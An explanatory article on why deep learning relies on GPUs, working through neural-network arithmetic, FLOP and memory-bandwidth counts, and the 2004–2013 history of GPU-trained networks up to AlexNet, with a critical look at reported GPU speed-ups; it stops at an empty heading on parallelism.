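# Deep learning and its demand for hardware: GPUs, parallel computing and the dispute over what sets the pace of progress

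## What a neural network computes and why the work can be done in parallel

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights using examples until the outputs are right or close to it. Systems that recognise images, translate text or hold a conversation now use this method. Almost all of the computation consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Since the early 2010s, researchers have done most of it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images, which have many simple arithmetic units working at once.

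Demand for such chips has grown enormously, and researchers disagree about how much the added hardware has contributed to progress in deep learning. Some credit most of the progress to compute, meaning the amount of arithmetic a computer performs for a task, or its capacity to perform it. Others give at least as much credit to better algorithms, meaning better network designs and training methods. Much of the disagreement concerns quantities that follow directly from a network's arithmetic, which is simple enough to do by hand for a tiny network.

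### Layers, weights and the forward pass

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, describes the basic kind of network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). Each function is a layer, which turns one list of numbers into the next. The number of layers is the network's depth, hence the term "deep learning". Each number in a layer's output is a unit, and all layers before the last are hidden layers.

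The units in a layer all do the same calculation. Each multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products, and then usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The non-linear step takes little computation, but without it a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

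Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and feed it the numbers 1 and 2. Suppose the first hidden unit has weights 1 and 1, and the second has weights 3 and −1. Then:

- first hidden unit: 1×1 + 1×2 = 3
- second hidden unit: 3×1 + (−1)×2 = 1

Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the output unit has weights 2 and −1, the output is 2×3 + (−1)×1 = 5. This computation from input to output is called the forward pass. Neither hidden unit needs the other's value, so both can be computed at the same time. The output unit needs both values, so it has to be computed after them.

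### Loss, backpropagation and gradient descent

Suppose the network outputs 5 and the right answer is 4. Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, here (5 − 4)² = 1. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. This requires each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly.

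Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the gradients in one sweep from the output back to the input; artint.info's *Supervised Machine Learning* explains both. In the example, the loss changes at a rate of 2 per unit of output, since the derivative of (y − 4)² at y = 5 is 2. The first output weight multiplies a hidden value of 3, so its gradient is 2×3 = 6, and the second has gradient 2×1 = 2. The gradients of the hidden values are 2×2 = 4 and 2×(−1) = −2. Multiplying these by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the gradients of the four first-layer weights, which are 4 and 8 for the first unit and −2 and −4 for the second.

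Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.01, the output weights become 1.94 and −1.02, and the first-layer weights become 0.96, 0.92, 3.02 and −0.96. With these new weights, the same input gives an output of 4.31, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.1.

In practice, training repeats this cycle many thousands of times, usually with a small batch of examples at each step. The computer works out the gradients for each example, averages them and updates the weights once. Every example passes through the same weights, and no example's result depends on any other's.

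### Counting the arithmetic

A layer's weights can be written as a grid with a row for each input and a column for each output. Applying the layer to a list of inputs is then a matrix multiplication. So is applying it to a batch of 100 examples, whose inputs form a grid of 100 rows that is multiplied by the grid of weights. *All About Rooflines*, part of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

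A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example, so the forward pass for one example takes a million of these multiply-adds. Practitioners count in FLOP, floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A multiply-add is therefore two FLOP. (FLOP/s, with the "/s", is a speed: the number of FLOP done per second.)

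The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because, for a layer in the middle of a network, it has to produce two sets of gradients, one for the weights and one for the layer's inputs. The update uses the weight gradients, and the previous layer uses the input gradients to continue the sweep. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, derives both from the chain rule. If C = AB, where A holds the inputs and B the weights, the weight gradients are Aᵀ(∂L/∂C) and the input gradients are (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, where L is the loss and the superscript T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Each takes a matrix multiplication the same size as the one in the forward pass. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the finished network on it, which is called inference.

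| 1,000-input, 1,000-output layer | Multiply-adds | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, one example | 1 million | 2 million |
| Forward pass, batch of 100 | 100 million | 200 million |
| Forward and backward, batch of 100 | 300 million | 600 million |

The factor of three is an approximation, and the research institute Epoch AI worked out where it fails. The first layer's backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass, because training doesn't need gradients for the raw data. This is why the hand-worked network needs six multiplications forward and eight back, well short of double. Updating the weights adds 2 FLOP per weight under plain gradient descent, which equals the forward pass for a single example but is 0.3% of the total for the batch of 100. Adam, a popular and more elaborate update rule that takes about 18 FLOP per weight, would add only 3%. Epoch AI checked the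 analysis by running small networks under a profiler, which logs the operations performed. The profiler miscounts some operations, so the derivation is stronger evidence than the measurements, but both put the ratio of backward to forward operations close to two to one for deep networks and large batches.

Little of this work has to happen in order, so it suits parallel computing, which means splitting a calculation into parts that run at the same time. The forward pass of the batch produces 100,000 output numbers, and a machine with enough arithmetic units could start on all of them at once. Layers do have to run one after another, so a network of 60 layers needs 60 steps in sequence forward and 60 back, but each step contains millions of operations or far more. Many other programs have to do a larger share of their work in order. Under Amdahl's law, that sequential share limits how much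 parallel computing can speed up a calculation. If 1% of the work is sequential, no number of processors can make the calculation more than 100 times faster.

### Why a graphics chip suits the work

A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, has to run any program quickly, including programs full of decisions. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) describes the wasted work and energy use that result. A modern CPU core may have 60 instructions in progress at once, and about 15 of them are branches, where the next step depends on a result the processor does not have yet. The processor predicts the result and works ahead. To keep wasted work down to 10%, it would have to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time. On standard benchmark programs, an Intel Core i7 threw away 19% of its instructions on average. CPUs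 also carry several levels of cache, small fast memories that hold recently used data, and these often use about half the processor's energy.

Matrix multiplication needs hardly any of this machinery, because it has no uncertain branches and the programmer knows beforehand which numbers the chip will need and when. A GPU can therefore fetch one instruction and have many arithmetic units carry it out at the same time on different data. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming platform, a CPU runs a few tens of threads, or sequences of operations, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly. The GPU also devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic and fewer to caching and control.

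Graphics pushed chips toward parallel computing because pixels, like the units in a layer, do not depend on one another. Course slides from MIT (2022) give the example of a 4K screen refreshed 60 times a second. If the chip draws each pixel about five times per frame because objects overlap, it handles 2.4 billion pixels a second. A simple lighting rule of four multiply-adds per pixel takes roughly ten billion multiply-adds a second, and a real game needs tens to hundreds of times more.

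In lecture slides, Fatahalian (2011) compared an Intel Core i7 CPU with 730 million transistors to an AMD Radeon HD 5870 GPU with 2.2 billion. The CPU's peak speed was about 100 billion FLOP/s and the GPU's about 2.7 trillion, so the GPU could do about 27 times as much arithmetic per second with about three times as many transistors. At those speeds, the 600 million FLOP in the table would take 6 milliseconds on the CPU and about 0.2 on the GPU, but real programs rarely reach peak speed.

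Designers have since taken the trade further. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), in use since 2015, runs little besides neural networks. Hennessy and Patterson report that a grid of 65,536 multiply-add units takes up 29% of its area and control takes up 2%, and that it ran Google's inference work 29 times faster than a general-purpose CPU. Chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic, whether TPUs or GPUs, are called accelerators. NVIDIA's B200, a recent GPU, has 148 "streaming multiprocessors", which Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200* likens to CPU cores.

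Parallel chips also gained an advantage when processor clock speeds levelled off around 2003. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's projection that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year (his 1965 version) or every two years (his 1975 revision). For decades, single processors got faster as transistor counts rose. Then faster chips began to run too hot, and in 2004 Intel abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip, as *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software* recounted in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Transistor counts kept rising, so most of the further gains went to programs that could do many things at once.

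### Memory bandwidth

Counting FLOP leaves out the time it takes to move numbers to the arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and those units, and it often limits how fast the chip can compute. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, this is because memory cells respond in tens of nanoseconds, while transistors switch in less than one. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

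NVIDIA's H100, a GPU one generation older than the B200, can do about 989 trillion FLOP/s and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to How To Scale Your Model, so it can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to load one byte. If it ran the 1,000-by-1,000 layer on a single example, with each number stored in two bytes, it would take 0.6 microseconds to load the million weights and 0.002 microseconds to do the arithmetic. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

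Processing examples in batches reduces the data movement per example, because the chip loads the weights once and uses them for every example. With 100 examples, the forward pass needs 0.2 microseconds of arithmetic and about 0.7 of data movement, so data movement is still the limit. The textbook's rule of thumb is that a GPU needs a batch of about 300 before arithmetic becomes the limit. That assumes layers much wider than the batch, and for a layer of only 1,000 units the same calculation gives roughly 700. In a language model the batch counts tokens, the word fragments that make up text, so a few pages of writing are enough. Weights already in the small, fast memory on the chip itself also avoid most of the delay. Larger matrices help too, because doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the data by only four.

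The problem is as old as the use of GPUs for neural networks. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on an NVIDIA card took about 20 milliseconds. It attributes only 0.5% of that to computation and the rest to moving data between the computer's main memory and the card. The 0.5% is hard to believe, because it implies 2 billion FLOP in a tenth of a millisecond, or 20 trillion FLOP/s, seven times the peak of the Radeon chip in Fatahalian's comparison. But even at the Radeon's full speed the arithmetic would take only about 4% of the 20 milliseconds, so the conclusion that moving data took most of the time still holds. To reduce these transfers, Raina, Madhavan and Ng kept the weights on the card permanently and sent over training examples in large chunks.

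### The quantities in dispute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates it as the table suggests, by adding the FLOP of a forward and a backward pass and multiplying by the number of passes, which is the number of training examples times the number of times training goes through them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, applies this formula to the original 2017 transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A forward pass took about 310 million FLOP per token, and training ran for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens. Multiplying these figures together, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A popular shortcut, 6 FLOP per weight per token, would give about 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too high, because many of that model's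 weights are in lookup tables that involve no multiplication.

When developers publish too little to count operations, Epoch AI estimates the total from the hardware and training time. OpenAI reported that one image model took about 2,500 days of computing on NVIDIA's V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and assuming the chips achieved 30% of that peak, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak, so the result depends heavily on the percentage assumed. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates could be off by a factor of three either way, and the count treats a 16-bit operation as equal to a more precise 32-bit one.

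The training compute a developer can afford is its spending on hardware multiplied by hardware efficiency. Spending on hardware covers buying or renting chips, and hardware efficiency is how much arithmetic a chip delivers per dollar (or per unit of energy, where stated). A developer who spends twice as much on chips that deliver twice as much per dollar gets four times the compute.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a given test score and a new one needs half that, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, even on identical chips. Gains from better code can be harder to classify. Hennessy and Patterson cite an experiment in which programmers made one matrix multiplication run more than 62,000 times faster on the same Intel processor by rewriting the Python code in a faster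 language and tuning it to the chip. Such a gain belongs with hardware efficiency, because the chip delivers more arithmetic per dollar while the method needs as many FLOP as before.

Writers often use "compute efficiency" for gains in either hardware or algorithms, which makes it easy to count an improvement twice or credit it to the wrong cause. From here on, "hardware efficiency" means how much arithmetic a dollar buys, and "algorithmic efficiency" means how much arithmetic a training method needs.

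## How neural networks moved to graphics processors, 2004 to 2013

Graphics chips are well suited to matrix multiplication, but in the early 2000s they accepted only drawing instructions, so anyone who wanted to run a neural network on one had to write the network as a drawing job. A few groups did this from 2004 on. NVIDIA introduced a general programming language for its cards in 2007, and by 2011 networks trained on GPUs were winning image-recognition contests. Papers from those years report speed-ups of 2 to 115 times over ordinary processors. Much of that spread comes from how well the researchers programmed the ordinary processors used for comparison.

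### Networks written as graphics

Programmers typically stored the inputs and weights as the pixels of an image, then wrote the multiplication as a rule for colouring the pixels of a new image. Gauntt (2010) surveyed these early efforts. One implementation from 2004 mixed calls to DirectX, Microsoft's programming interface for games, with hand-tuned assembly code, which tied it to particular hardware.

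Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to run a network that finds text in images, and measured a 20-fold speedup. They collected many lists of inputs and weights and combined them into a single matrix multiplication on the card, instead of multiplying one list of inputs by one list of weights at a time. Modern accelerators depend on the same batching.

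Steinkraus, Buck and Simard followed in 2005 with a two-layer network on a GPU. In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used a GPU to run convolutional networks, a design for images, to process documents. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues called the speed-ups from both efforts "relatively modest", but credited the two groups with showing how machine learning could use GPUs. They described the programs of that period as hard to write and debug.

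### CUDA

In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), an extension of the widely used programming language C. The programmer writes an ordinary function, and each thread on the graphics card runs a copy of it on its own piece of the data.

Raina and colleagues describe the GeForce GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 small processors in 30 groups of eight. Threads run in blocks, each on one group of processors, and the threads in a block share 16 kilobytes of very fast memory. All threads can also reach the card's one gigabyte of main memory, which is slower, although the card can serve many threads at once if they read neighbouring addresses in order. A neural network fits this layout easily, because each block can handle one training example and each thread one unit.

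Three of the studies below used the GTX 280 GPU. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) lists its peak speed as 311 billion FLOP/s, or 933 billion for programs that can use its combined multiply-adds and an extra multiplication unit, and its memory bandwidth as 141 gigabytes per second. The paper's figures for a four-core Intel Core i7 CPU are 102 billion FLOP/s and 32 gigabytes per second.

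Jung's group moved to CUDA quickly. *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008) describes a text detector that ran about 15 times faster than on a CPU. It used the CPU's several cores alongside the GPU. Running on the GPU alone was about four times slower, so the GPU by itself was only about four times faster than the CPU.

### Raina, Madhavan and Ng: keep the weights on the card

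Raina, Madhavan and Ng wanted to train deep belief networks with about 100 million weights. These networks learn from unlabelled examples one layer at a time, and the published ones they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Clusters of ordinary computers were a poor fit because each update to the weights depends on the one before it, so machines could not simply process different examples and pool their results at the end.

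To limit the time lost to slow transfers, they kept the weights on the card and sent examples over in large chunks, an approach they offered as a template for other learning algorithms. Between transfers, the card takes a small batch of the examples it already holds (192 in their experiments), computes the update in parallel, applies it, and moves on to the next batch. The finished weights go back to the computer only at the end. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the updates, which require no transfers between the computer and the card. The comparison machine had two CPU cores running at 3.16 GHz and used the faster of two highly tuned matrix libraries. The table gives the time to process a million examples for a single layer, including data transfers.

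| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the GPU, which works more efficiently on large matrices. Their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown contributed more. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grows about 9-fold, the GPU's time grows 7.5-fold, and the CPU's time grows 31-fold. The GPU's time per weight therefore fell slightly, while the CPU's more than tripled. If the CPU had kept its second-row pace, the 45-million-weight layer would have taken it about 9 hours, and the speed-up would have been about 19. The reported speed-up of 72 is therefore too high as a comparison of the two chips, although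 anyone training that layer with that library in 2009 did face a choice between 29 minutes and a day and a half.

The gain also shrank when the network did not consist of large matrices. In a second design, each group of 192 hidden units saw only one 24-by-24-pixel patch of the image and had its own weights. Each patch therefore needed 576 × 192 weights, about 110,000, and the smaller of two test models had 256 overlapping patches, for a total of 28 million weights. The GPU was 9.4 times faster than the CPU on this model and 10.1 times faster on the larger one, which had 54 million weights. The card had to do many small matrix multiplications instead of one large one, and a small multiplication has too little independent work to occupy all the processors while some of them wait for memory. The GPU took about three times as long per weight as it did on the fully connected layer of 37 million.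 Even so, this design brought Raina and colleagues near their target, because they could train a four-layer network with 96 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks.

### Cireşan and colleagues: plain networks, trained for longer

In 2010, most researchers thought plain deep networks trained poorly. Gradients shrink as backpropagation passes them down through the layers, so the lowest layers hardly learn. The usual remedies were to pre-train each layer on unlabelled data or use designs with few weights. Cireşan, Meier, Gambardella and Schmidhuber, at a Swiss institute, suspected that plain networks needed more training than anyone had given them.

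They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their networks had between 1.3 and 12.1 million weights, and they trained them with ordinary backpropagation, updating the weights after each image. To keep the networks from memorising the training set, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped every image differently on each pass. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. Size helped, as the smallest network had an error rate of 0.49% after 23 hours of training. Depth alone was not enough to match the best result, since a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each had an error rate of 0.44%.

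The best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, and it trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. Cireşan and colleagues measured a 40-fold speed-up over a CPU for the forward and backward passes. Warping the images took 5–15% of the time, and the GPU sped that part up only 10-fold. At those rates, training on the CPU would have taken about 170 to 184 days. A research group can wait five days for a result, but few would wait six months to find out whether an unfashionable idea works, and this experiment needed five networks.

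Even this run used little of the card's arithmetic capacity. Each weight update takes about 6 FLOP, counting the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the weight. At the reported peak of 5 billion updates per second, the card was doing about 30 billion FLOP/s, a tenth of the lower of its two peak figures. The card also had to read each four-byte weight for the forward pass, read it again for the backward pass, then read and rewrite it for the update. That came to 16 bytes per update, or 80 gigabytes per second, more than half of what its memory could deliver. Updating after every image left the arithmetic units idle while they waited for data, as running a layer on a single example did.

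The 2010 paper ends by suggesting that hardware progress may matter more than advances in algorithms. But the image-warping method, which Simard and colleagues had published in 2003, is evidence against crediting hardware alone. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), small networks with 800 hidden units had error rates of about 1.8% without warped images and about 0.7% with them. The same paper lowered the record error rate on MNIST to 0.31% by averaging the outputs of seven large networks, which GPU training had made practical.

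### Convolutional networks

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the whole image, using the same weights at every position. The layer therefore has few weights and does a lot of arithmetic with each. This makes it a better match for a GPU than the plain networks above, because the card can do many operations for each number it loads.

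Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, worked out how to get that benefit on a GTX 285, a close relative of the GTX 280. They gave each training image its own block of threads, so the card's 30 groups of processors could handle 30 images at once. A single layer's output for one image could fill a megabyte, far more than the 16 kilobytes of fast memory in each group. The program therefore kept only a strip of the image there, 70 pixels by 8, and moved the strip two rows at a time. Each pixel was used in 128 calculations once loaded, so the program's speed was limited by arithmetic rather than memory access. One training pass on a large network took 34 milliseconds per image on the card and 3,752 on the CPU. Across various networks, they measured speed-ups of 95 to 115 times.

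The card also influenced the design of the network. Scherer and Behnke merged two kinds of layer that convolutional networks normally keep separate, because this cut the memory needed for each set of outputs to a quarter. Their program was fast, but the network had an error rate of 8.6% on NORB, a set of photographs of toy-like 3D objects, when the best published result was 2.87%.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, described a GPU program in which the number of layers, the filter sizes and the connections were all adjustable. It trained large networks in days instead of months. They reported the best error rates published up to then on NORB (2.53%) and CIFAR-10 (19.51%), a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST.

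Faster training made it practical to repeat experiments as well as to train larger networks. On NORB, the group trained the same network 100 times from different random starting weights. The errors ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so anyone comparing two designs from a single run of each could easily have picked the worse one. Each run needed about five passes through the data at roughly 35 minutes a pass, so the 100 runs would take one card about 12 days. The group had four cards in one computer. Their program also ran two to three times faster when they replaced a GTX 285 with the newer GTX 480 and changed nothing else.

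### Were the speed-ups real?

In June 2010 Lee and colleagues at Intel, which sells CPUs, disputed claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. They took 14 common calculations, tuned most of them separately for each chip, used the best existing code for the rest, and compared a GTX 280 GPU with a Core i7-960 CPU. On average the GPU was 2.5 times faster. Sorting and a physics calculation ran faster on the CPU. The largest speedup, 14.9 times, was on a collision-detection routine that could use the GPU's special graphics circuits.

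The two calculations that matter for neural networks both had above-average speedups on the GPU. Matrix multiplication was 3.9 times faster, at 364 billion FLOP/s against 94 billion on the CPU, and convolution was 2.8 times faster. These results favour the GPU because they leave out the time to copy data to the card, though a program that keeps its weights on the card avoids most of that copying.

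According to Lee and colleagues, the larger speedups in other papers came mostly from comparing carefully written GPU code with unoptimised CPU code, and sometimes from comparing a powerful graphics card with a laptop processor. One published fluid simulation had shown a 114-fold gain. After they reorganised the CPU version's memory use and ran it on all the CPU's cores, the gap was 5-fold.

Their objection also applies to the neural-network papers. A GPU's speed-up over a CPU can exceed the ratio of the chips' peak speeds only if the CPU program uses a smaller share of its chip's peak than the GPU program does. Scherer and Behnke reported a speed-up of around 110, although their card's peak of 1,063 billion FLOP/s was only about 11 times that of their Core i7. They state that their CPU version used a single thread. The CPU had four cores, each able to apply one instruction to four numbers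 at once, so a program that used one core and handled one number at a time would use a sixteenth of the chip's capacity. If theirs did so, using the whole chip could have cut the gap to about 7.

The same correction can be applied to the 190 days. Cireşan and colleagues give few details of their CPU program, but they remark that instructions that process four numbers at a time could give at most a 4-fold gain and that using several cores "is not easy either", which suggests that their program used neither method. With perfect use of both on their four-core machine, the gap would shrink from 40-fold to 2.5-fold, and the best network would have taken 12 days. Real programs rarely scale perfectly, so the plausible range is 12 to about 190 days, and a skilled programmer would have come closer to 12.

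| Source | What ran | CPU version | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Fully connected layers | Tuned library, two cores | 13–73 |
| Raina and colleagues | Many small matrices | Tuned library, two cores | 9–10 |
| Scherer and Behnke | Convolutional networks | One thread | 95–115 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | Plain deep networks | Few details given | 40 |
| Lee and colleagues | Matrix multiplication | Tuned, four cores | 3.9 |
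| Lee and colleagues | Convolution | Tuned, four cores | 2.8 |

Intel had an interest in the outcome, and critics objected to the choice of card. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, noted that NVIDIA's GTX 280, released in June 2008, was two generations out of date, while the Core i7-960 was recent. The complaint is fair. If matrix multiplication gained as much from a newer card as the convolutional program of Cireşan and colleagues did, the gap would have been a factor of 8 to 12 in 2010.

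Intel was not alone in its doubts. In *On the limits of GPU acceleration* (2010), Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech tuned both CPU and GPU versions of three scientific calculations and offered their findings as a "small 'wet blanket'" on the enthusiasm. Those calculations involve irregular memory access, which GPUs handle badly, so they are less relevant to neural networks than Lee's matrix multiplication. Reported speedups for neural networks also varied widely. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a range of 2 to 24 times, depending on the network.

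The most defensible estimate for about 2010, then, is that one card ran 4 to 12 times as fast as one well-programmed CPU. The rest of the reported speed-ups came from better programming, which would have helped CPUs too. Few researchers did that work on CPUs, but on GPUs they had to, because CUDA programs run badly unless the programmer divides the work into threads and plans the memory traffic. A desktop computer could also hold several cards, and four of them would run 16 to 48 times as fast as the one CPU, provided the work divided cleanly, as it does when each card trains a separate network.

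### Contest wins and AlexNet

Records on MNIST impressed specialists, but recognising handwritten digits was an easy problem by then. The first notable contest win came in August 2011, when a group of convolutional networks trained on GPUs, with their outputs averaged, won a traffic-sign recognition competition in San Jose, California. After the deadline the organisers revealed that people had misclassified 1.19% of the same test images, more than the networks had. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls this the first superhuman result in a controlled visual recognition contest. Its author, Schmidhuber, was on the winning team, but he limits the claim to narrow visual domains.

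ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs, was a much harder test. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million photographs for training, in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a variant of the network, later named AlexNet, that they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

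AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. Krizhevsky trained it on two GTX 580 cards in five to six days. He used two because the 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory. The team put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers to limit communication time. The two-card network had a five-guess error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and took slightly less time to train.

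Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and their own patience were the main limits on the network's size, and that all their experiments suggested the results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. They did not compare their program with a CPU version. If a GPU were 4 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU, as Lee and colleagues found for matrix multiplication, the 10 to 12 card-days of training would take 40 to 48 days on a single CPU. If the CPU program were unoptimised and the gap were 40-fold, training would take more than a year. A team could in principle wait six weeks for one run, but testing many designs requires many runs.

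Some of AlexNet's advantage came from its activation function rather than its chips. Earlier networks mostly used functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs, making their gradients very small. AlexNet used ReLU, which does not flatten out for positive inputs. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLU reached 25% training error in a sixth as many steps as the same network with tanh. Each step takes about the same arithmetic, so this is roughly a 6-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency on that test, larger than the GPU's 4-fold advantage over a tuned CPU. Krizhevsky and colleagues said they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older functions.

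Other choices used more computation to improve accuracy. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. This roughly doubled the number of steps, but without it the network fitted its training images far too closely and did worse on new ones. To enlarge the training set, the team also cropped and mirrored the images, producing 2,048 variations of each. A CPU did this for the next batch while the GPUs trained on the current one, so it took no extra time. The team wrote that without these variations they would have had to use much smaller networks. Collections of millions of labelled images had also only recently become possible, and earlier sets had tens of thousands. AlexNet needed the cards, the data and the training methods together, and the contest result does not show how much of the margin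 each one contributed.

### Google's 16,000 cores against twelve GPUs

In the same year, Google instead used a very large number of ordinary processors. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. The network was too large for one machine, so each copy was spread across 169 machines. Five copies trained on different portions of the data and exchanged updates through central servers.

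Le and colleagues wanted to find out whether a network could learn to recognise objects from unlabelled images. After training, they tested how well each unit's output alone separated faces from other images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, against 64.8% for always answering "not a face". When they removed images containing faces from the training set and trained again, the best unit fell to 72.5%, no better than simple filters, so the network had learned about faces from the videos. Other units responded to cats and to human bodies. They also used the trained network as a starting point for sorting ImageNet pictures into 20,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, a 70% relative improvement on the best earlier result.

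A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, did much the same thing with three machines. ("COTS HPC" means high-performance computing with commodity off-the-shelf parts.) Each machine held four GTX 680 cards, for a total of twelve GPUs, and a fast InfiniBand network connected the machines. Their neural network had 1.8 billion weights and a design very close to Google's, and it trained in a couple of days. Its best face-detecting unit was right 88.2% of the time on a similar test. Andrew Ng was an author of both papers and of the 2009 paper with Raina and Madhavan. Bryan Catanzaro, a co-author of the 2013 paper, worked at NVIDIA.

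Comparing three machines with a thousand is a poor measure of the chips. If Google's cores were about as fast as those of the Core i7, with a peak of 25.6 billion FLOP/s each, its 16,000 cores had a combined peak of about 400 trillion FLOP/s. Coates and colleagues estimated that each of their cards could reach about 1 trillion with well-written code, or 12 trillion in total. On that assumption, Google had more than 30 times as much computing capacity but took about as long to train a smaller network. Most of the difference must therefore lie in how much of that capacity was used for training. Google's software had to move data between a thousand machines and keep running when some of them failed, and it was designed so that other researchers could use it without writing any communication code. Coates and colleagues wrote and tuned their code for one kind of card.

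They ran into the same problem with small matrices that Raina's group had met in 2009. Each unit in their network took input from only a small region of the image, and their first GPU code reached 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They changed the network slightly, grouping the units into blocks of about 96 that all took input from the same region, and fed in 96 images at a time. This turned the calculation into a series of reasonably large matrix multiplications and raised the speed of the forward step to 885 billion FLOP/s, close to the 1,080 billion that the card achieved on ordinary matrix multiplication.

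Coates and colleagues then used all 16 of their machines, with 64 GPUs in total, to train a network with 11.2 billion weights in about three days. It was more than six times as large as any earlier network they knew of, but it did worse on the test than the smaller network. Its best face unit scored 86.5%, down from 88.2%. The score for human bodies fell from 80.2% to 74.5%, and for cats from 73.0% to 69.4%. Further tuning improved the figures slightly. The team had kept almost the same design as the network with a billion weights, and they thought networks of the new size might need new algorithms.

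## How training is spread over many chips and what slows it

AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. NVIDIA's A100, the leading GPU of the time, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Training on a single chip would also take too long. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that training GPT-3 would take 288 years on one V100, the GPU before the A100, and 34 days on 1,024 A100s. Engineers therefore have to divide both the network and the data among many chips, which have to exchange results throughout the run.

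### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

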